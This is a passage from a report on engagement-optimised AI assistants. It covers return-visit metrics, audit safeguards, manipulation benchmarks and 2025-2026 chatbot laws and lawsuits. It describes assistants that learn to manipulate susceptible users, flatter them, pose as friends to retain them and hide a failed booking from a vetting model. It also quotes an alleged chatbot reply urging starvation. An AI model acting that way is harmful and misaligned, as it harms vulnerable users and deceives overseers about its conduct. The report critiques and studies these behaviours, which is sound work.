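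Giving up a skill isn't always a loss. A shop owner may be glad never to write another formula, just as most people are content to let a calculator do long division. But a student with an exam in June needs to learn the method, which was the purpose of the homework. The finished work looks the same in both cases, and the student will probably rate the assistant higher that evening if it gives the full answer.

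I think task-bounded use is safer when something outside the conversation soon contradicts a bad answer. Otherwise, having a goal mainly limits how long people stay.

### From homework to confidant

A general assistant that someone first uses for a task can become a companion within months. Suppose a student asks in September for help balancing chemical equations. In October she mentions that she is afraid of failing, and the assistant reassures her before explaining the next exercise. In November she begins by describing her day. By December she talks to it every night about her parents and seldom about chemistry.

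A student may start using an assistant for homework and gradually begin having personal conversations with it, without ever choosing a companion product. The company may still classify her as a student and count her frequent returns as a success. It could give positive reactions less weight in personal conversations than in homework sessions, but it would first have to distinguish the two. That can be difficult, because when she writes "I can't do this any more", she may mean a homework question or her life at home.

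Several product features make this shift easier. With memory, the assistant can ask about her parents the next day, so closing the window no longer ends the subject. Memory is useful because it also saves her from explaining everything again. These daily talks may also strengthen her preference for confiding in AI, as they did in the 28-day ChatGPT trial.

Unprompted messages remove the other limit, which is that the user starts the conversation. A reminder to revise serves a task the student set if she asked for it. But if the assistant writes "How did it go with your mum?" on its own initiative, her answer will count as a return visit even though she had no reason to come. Meta's characters already send unprompted pictures.

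Advertising changes which of her evenings is worth most to the company. The company can show her few advertisements when she solves her equations in five minutes, but many when she talks about her parents for two hours. OpenAI was already working on advertising in 2025.

Adding a video feed to an assistant's app would put an open feed alongside the task-bounded conversations. A student could finish her chemistry homework with the assistant and stay to watch clips, and both activities would count as use of the assistant if the company reported only a single number of daily users. The company could report the figures separately, and would need to do so to learn whether the assistant was getting better at chemistry.

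### OpenAI's stated aim and its return rates

In August 2025, OpenAI set a task-bounded standard for ChatGPT: users should leave "having done what [they] came for". But it also treats return visits as a sign of usefulness.

It is hard to measure whether users did what they came for, as the 67 purchase conversations show, and the statement gives no figure for how often users succeed. Return visits are easy to count every day, so they tend to influence a company more than user success does, whatever its priorities.

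The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose each visit completes the user's task with probability s, and a user whose visit fails tries again with probability r. The average number of visits per task is then

1 / (1 − r(1 − s))

Suppose the probability r that a user returns after a failed visit is 0.8. An assistant that succeeds on 90% of visits gets 1.09 visits per task, and users eventually complete 98% of their tasks. An assistant that succeeds on half of visits gets 1.67 visits per task, or 53% more, although users complete only 83% of their tasks.

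Over months, disappointed users will bring the assistant fewer tasks. In this example, its lead in visits disappears once these users take more than about 35% of their tasks elsewhere. Monthly returns therefore reflect usefulness better than daily returns, because users have had time to look for alternatives. The growth target that Turley linked to in October 2025 was for daily active users.

Even long-term return rates may reflect quality mainly while people are deciding whether to adopt a product. Amplitude's *The eval signal that predicts 3x agent retention* analysed more than 20,000 regular users of the company's business analytics software who also used its new AI agent. It reports that session quality strongly predicted which new users of an AI product stayed, but was almost unrelated to retention among established users. The data are the vendor's own and show only correlations, and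 people often can't choose the software they use at work. But if ChatGPT's users behave similarly, the return rate of its longest-standing users is a poor measure of whether it still helps them.

OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will want ChatGPT to do more and will keep subscribing. This is persuasive for someone who uses it to prepare invoices, but weaker for the kinds of help OpenAI describes in the same statement. One of its three examples is preparing for a tough conversation with a boss, possibly with a pep talk, and another is untangling one's thoughts when feeling stuck. Neither has a result that OpenAI could check, and the need for the second kind of help can return every evening.

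The break reminder in the same announcement illustrates the difficulty. It appears after a long session, with a question about whether it is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A user who wants to stop has to press "This was helpful", even if the session didn't help. If OpenAI counted those presses as satisfaction, it could have recorded the woman with the kettle as satisfied even though her refund had failed.

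Agents could make OpenAI's stated aim easier to test. OpenAI says ChatGPT can now book a doctor's appointment while the user is away from the app, and the company could check whether the booking was made. For other conversations, it could ask a random sample of users the next day whether they had done what they came for, then compare the answers across versions in an A/B test. If one version brought more people back each day but didn't increase the share who said yes, OpenAI would have to choose which of its two measures to prioritize.

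## Safeguards in training, testing, company policy and law

Someone approving or auditing a tuned assistant can check its training, its trials with users and the decision to release it. Experiments support some of these checks, while others rest on reasonable but little-tested arguments. Laws now require a few of the checks, mostly for products that children use.

### Checks during training

An auditor should first examine how much influence user signals have. Meta's tests with heart reactions support keeping their weight small, but they don't show that a small weight is safe, because some harm appeared even at the smallest weight tested. The auditor should ask for results at several weights, including zero, because without a zero-weight version nobody can tell which changes came from the user signal.

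A company can also use signals only to filter training data, as Meta's role-play team did, but a strict filter can add much more flattery than a mild one. Suppose the scores from a user-signal model follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.3 with flattery. Keeping only the best-scoring tenth of replies would make the training examples 0.53 standard deviations more flattering than average, while discarding only the worst-scoring tenth would make them 0.06 standard deviations more flattering. The correlation is invented, but the first filter would add about nine times as much flattery at any positive correlation. Chai's results with star ratings suggest that discarding the worst replies also makes better use of users' ratings.

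Another safeguard is to count approval only when a reply reaches a minimum helpfulness score. Meta's researchers proposed this but did not test it. Its value depends on how helpfulness is judged. People in the experiments on quarrels gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, so flattery would easily pass a minimum based on users' own ratings. Paid evaluators can also approve wrong answers that look convincing. The rule is most reliable when the score comes from something outside the conversation, such as a program's full test suite or a record of payments.

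Training should stop when the reward keeps rising but real outcomes stop improving. Meta's role-play team adopted a 65% limit on win rates for this purpose, based on one failed release. A company with a measurable outcome can compare it directly with the reward. Here are invented results for an assistant that handles refunds.

| Training steps | Average reward | Refunds that reached the customer |
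|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 500 | 1.4 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 1,500 | 2.1 | 81% |

The company should probably return to the version at 1,000 steps. But if it checked only 400 refunds per version, chance alone could produce a gap of about five percentage points. It would need to check about 700 per version for a four-point fall to exceed the usual margin of error. An auditor should ask whether the company checked outcomes and how many it checked.

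### Checks with users

Companies should report results for susceptible users separately from the average, because in the experiments with simulated users, an assistant learned to manipulate 2% of them while average ratings rose. A company seldom knows who is susceptible, but it can report separately on its heaviest users and on personal conversations. It can also test the assistant with scripted conversations in which the user is lonely, gullible or looking for permission to do something harmful.

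Labels that identify susceptible people are dangerous because an assistant can use them to decide whom to manipulate, as the simulated assistant did with similar descriptions. A company that labels users for an audit should keep the labels out of the assistant's memory and training data.

Asking people days later whether a conversation helped can reveal harm they couldn't see at the time, though the evidence is mixed. Some Claude users came to regret messages they had sent on its advice, but those who had adopted a false belief still approved of the conversation. A factual question will often work better than one about satisfaction. The shop employee who was pleased with his formula, for example, could be asked whether the totals matched his accounts. People who answer such surveys aren't typical, so the company should compare answers between users randomly assigned to different versions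 of the assistant instead of treating the answers as a success rate.

Keeping some users on an old version for months lets a company detect gradual drift and learn whether a new version's appeal lasts. The best evidence for this practice is the month-long trial of warm and cold models, in which much of the warm versions' appeal wore off. Holding back 1% of users would give a service with 900 million users a comparison group of nine million, but a companion app with 100,000 users would get only 1,000. With a group that small, a retention rate near 40% would be uncertain by about three points either way. The old version must still receive urgent safety fixes, or the comparison would expose people to known dangers.

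### Who can stop a release

OpenAI promised after April 2025 that problems with behaviour could block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. The GPT-4o episode is a good argument for such a rule, but no published record shows how often the rule has stopped a release. An auditor should ask which release candidates were rejected and why. The limit for acceptable flattery scores also needs to be set before the A/B results arrive, because a bad score is much easier to excuse once people know that the new version brings users back.

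In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies for similar protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children's chatbots, reproduces their requests. The attorneys general wanted companies to separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety, and to judge leaders on safety as well as growth. They also asked for independent testing before release, published results on sycophancy, and a way to recall a model that companies can't fix. These requests cover more of how companies tune assistants than most of the laws that followed, but have no legal force by themselves.

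Companies should keep the tests they use to block a release out of training. When researchers used a second model to veto harmful examples during training, the assistant learned to hide a failed booking in ways that the second model missed. A company that uses its release test in training may likewise get a model that passes the test but still flatters people.

### Tests for retention tactics and flattery

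DarkBench, published in 2025, consists of 660 prompts that test for six manipulative behaviors, including sycophancy and attempts to keep users coming back by posing as a friend. In the original study of 14 models, the language models used as judges found such behaviors in 48% of conversations on average. They found sycophancy in only 13%, but one version of Llama 3 posed as a friend to retain users in 97% of the conversations that tested for this. Companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

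INTIMA, also from 2025, uses 368 prompts based on what people write about their relationships with chatbots. It classifies each reply as strengthening the sense of companionship, keeping a boundary or doing neither. All four models in the original study strengthened companionship more often than they kept boundaries. This would be a concern in a homework assistant, but not necessarily in a product meant to provide companionship.

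HumaneBench tests models in 800 realistic situations, each with the model's normal instructions, with an instruction to put the user's well-being first, and with an instruction to disregard it. In the first round, in late 2025, most models became harmful when told to disregard well-being. This matters for products that tune behaviour through the system prompt, because one added sentence can undo what training achieved.

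An auditor can also test a particular product for flattery by collecting several hundred business plans and asking the assistant to assess each one twice, once as the user's own plan and once as a stranger's. If the assistant approves 62% of the plans when they are presented as the user's and 41% when they are presented as a stranger's, the 21-point gap measures how much it favours the user. Because both groups contain the same plans, differences in their quality can't explain the gap.

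Most of these tests use a single message and a single reply, so they miss behaviour that develops over time. They can't measure how a companion responds to a goodbye after an hour of chat, or what an assistant does with notes from last month. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards became "less reliable" as conversations grew longer, according to The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*. Even a small weakness adds up. If an assistant has a 2% chance of giving in to a harmful request each time the user repeats it, a single-turn test will find a failure rate of 2%. A user who asks 50 times will succeed with probability

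1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. The calculation treats every attempt as independent, and a real assistant may give in more readily after it has already agreed to something similar.

### What companies promise

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, an assistant should help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. A section added in October 2025 discourages replies that encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further and rules out actively optimising for engagement or reliance. It allows reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming.

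Outsiders can check some safeguards by testing the finished product. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Common Sense Media's testers found that the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

Outsiders can't check how a company chose which version of an assistant to release. The rules describe how an assistant should behave, and a company could follow them in training, then release whichever acceptable version brought the most users back. An auditor would need the reward weights, the A/B results and the rejected versions to find out whether this had happened. Companies sometimes disclose unflattering evidence, as Anthropic did when it tested its own reward model on disempowering replies.

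Companies can also withdraw a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for binding rules, says large AI companies have kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Technology leaders signed new voluntary principles at the White House in September 2026. Asked whether the agreement was binding, President Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

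### California's and New York's first companion laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not bots that only do customer service or technical work. The law, as published in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. For users they know to be minors, operators must provide a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

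None of these duties affects what a company trains on. An operator could reward its chatbot only for long sessions and still comply by interrupting each child's session every three hours.

An earlier version of the bill would have banned "reward systems" that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Neither provision is in the enacted law. "Reward systems" probably referred to rewards for users, such as surprises at unpredictable intervals, rather than the reward score used in training.

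New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also tell users that they are talking to an AI at the start of a session and every three hours, according to EIN Presswire's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*.

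### Adam's Law

California's governor signed a much broader law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

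The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing several things that engagement training might encourage. With users under 18, it must not:

- use excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context"
- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
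- claim a special understanding based on their relationship

Operators must also turn off push notifications and lasting memory of earlier chats by default, with a limited exception on memory for users aged 16 and 17. The default time limits are one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. The session limit is shorter than the 90 minutes that Chai's founder describes as typical.

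A June draft defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Business groups objected that the definition was subjective and hard to apply, and startups warned that its vagueness could lead to censorship. The final wording does not mention engagement, so an auditor can look for violations in transcripts without establishing a motive. However, it may miss an assistant that takes a teenager's side in every quarrel without praising anyone.

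The law may also not cover the most effective tactic in the experiments on goodbyes, which was to hint at something interesting "before you go". A companion that does this hasn't clearly discouraged a child from taking a break or told the child to come back often, whereas one that pleads with the child to stay probably breaks the law.

#### Risk assessments and audits

Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators must assess its risks to children and document what they did to reduce those risks. The assessment must summarise any tests for each kind of harm, and operators that used only public benchmarks, such as DarkBench, must explain why they ran no other tests.

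The duty applies to updates that materially change a chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI described the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as subtle, and a company that believed this might have decided it didn't need an assessment. The final text requires assessments for new versions, although Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes them as annual.

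Independent auditors must examine the company's controls and its evidence that they work. The first audits are due by 2029, and further audits are due every two years and before any substantial change that the company's own assessment finds riskier for children. The full reports are confidential, but companies must publish a short summary. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and this probably includes most companies that sell only AI companions.

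The law also lets operators use personal information from a child's chats only as far as necessary to provide or maintain the service, protect safety or meet legal requirements. A court might decide that training a reward model on a child's thumbs-up is not necessary for any of these purposes. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked for an outright ban on training on children's conversations, but the enacted law does not include one.

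Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so one that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The law also removes SB 243's rules for known minors, so it seems to leave California without a required break reminder for children during the first half of 2027.

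### New York's second law and the European ban

New York's governor signed a stricter law on 28 October 2026. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that it takes effect in six months, but the date in the bill text is 1 January 2027. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that the law covers ordinary assistants as well as companions. Customer-service and technical bots are exempt only if they can't discuss other topics.

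The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars these chatbots from flattering minors, making emotional appeals to them or asking unprompted questions about their feelings. It also bars them from using personal matters that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If the chemistry student were under 18, her assistant could not ask the next day how things had gone with her mother.

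California prohibits excessive flattery, but New York prohibits all flattery without defining the word, so a cautious company might train its assistant never to tell a child that their question is good. The policy analyst Justine Gluck, quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

New York also bans replies that optimise engagement in ways that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. This rule comes closer than any other in these state laws to regulating the training objective, but it applies to replies rather than training and depends on the guardrails a company already has. If a company has no guardrail against teasers, the rule doesn't stop its chatbot from using them. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and can ask a court to order the destruction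 of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation of both adults and children since February 2025. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

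A distorting effect can be enough even if the company did not intend it, which could matter for an assistant that learns to manipulate users from thumbs-up ratings. But a regulator would still have to show significant harm and a manipulative technique. Ordinary flattery, or keeping a user talking for a few minutes after they say goodbye, would probably not qualify.

| Law | Disclosure, age checks or crisis response | Limits on replies | Effect on training |
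|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclosure, crisis response and breaks | Sexual content, for known minors | None |
| California SB 1119 | Age checks and crisis response | Flattery and pressure to return, for minors | Risk assessments of new versions, limits on children's data |
| New York's 2025 law | Disclosure and crisis response | None | None |
| New York's 2026 law | Age checks | Flattery, emotional appeals and engagement that overrides guardrails, for minors | Possible destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data |
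| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Indirect, since an unintended effect can count |

None of these laws stops a company from using adults' ratings, return visits or minutes of use as a reward. The new rules on flattery wouldn't have protected the café owner even if she lived in California or New York.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

In the United States, no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children, naming Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The FTC also asked how companies make money from engagement, which most of the state laws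 do not address.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency has not said whether it found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Courts may act against the pursuit of engagement before legislators do. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman for harm to her mental health from using Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, a commentary on the verdict, argues that it will help people who sue over AI companions. It may, but the verdict doesn't bind other courts and could be overturned on appeal. The case also concerned open feeds, not chatbots. A plaintiff who sues over a chatbot would have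 to show that a particular design choice caused the harm.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. It will limit how teenagers use the two platforms and pay states up to $18 billion over ten years, according to The Standard. Mondaq puts the maximum at $17.1 billion.

Several states have sued chatbot companies, but their claims are still only allegations. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its design "prioritises engagement over child wellbeing". An unredacted version of the complaint from October quotes a chatbot that allegedly told a user worried about their weight to starve for a week or two. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that it is unclear how the quoted chats came about. Character.AI has said it prioritises users'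 safety. The company filed for bankruptcy in October.

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the case to guide other plaintiffs and lawmakers whether Florida wins or loses. Boston 25 News reports that eight states brought their own suits against OpenAI in October, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults.

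Lawsuits can also produce evidence that audits don't. If a judge orders a company to hand over its records, plaintiffs may learn which versions of the assistant it rejected, what its staff warned about and how much weight it gave to return visits. But plaintiffs usually get these records years after the harm, and many cases settle before the public sees them. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled a suit over the death of a 14-year-old without disclosing the terms.

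### Free speech

American companies can argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. A federal judge rejected this defence in that suit in May 2025 and let most of the claims proceed. Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed the decision, and the question remains open.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out the case for regulation. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects social media companies' choices about what to show. But in the same decision, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that this protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, makes the choice. On that reasoning, the First Amendment would give little protection to the stray goodbyes from Meta's assistant, because no employee chose them and they resulted from training that rewarded heart reactions.

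The argument is weaker when people carefully decide what a chatbot should say. Legal scholars cited by the committee accept that such a model may convey its makers' ideas. A company that trains its assistant to follow a detailed written constitution could therefore have a better free-speech defence than one that lets engagement data shape the replies. The committee's staff believe states can restrict an AI operating on its own, but they were analysing a bill for legislators, and courts may disagree.

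Restricting what an AI may say can also infringe users' right to receive information, even if the AI has no rights itself. A ban on emotional appeals or opinions could stop a chatbot from playing a sad character in a story that a 17-year-old is writing. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the industry group Tech:NYC warned that the "vague language" in New York's law could cut young people off from tools that help them learn.

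### Adults' choice

Most of the new American rules protect only children, partly because adults are allowed to choose things that are bad for them. Someone who lives alone may want a companion that praises them every evening, and the users who mourned GPT-4o knew what they were losing. But many adults in the experiments on quarrels thought the flattering assistant was objective, and people can't knowingly choose flattery that they mistake for an honest opinion. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, asked California to extend its bill to all users.

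Rules for children also affect adults. In New York, a company must apply the restrictions to each user until it has established that the user is an adult. In California, companies can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's protections. An adult may therefore have to give up some privacy to use a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

A visible setting for conversational style would respect adults' choices better than tuning the assistant on all users' reactions. A user who turns on an encouraging style knows why the replies have become kinder, and can turn it off before asking about, for example, a lease. The company would still have to choose the default for people who never open the settings, and it could choose the one that keeps them talking longest, so an auditor should ask which results it based that choice on.
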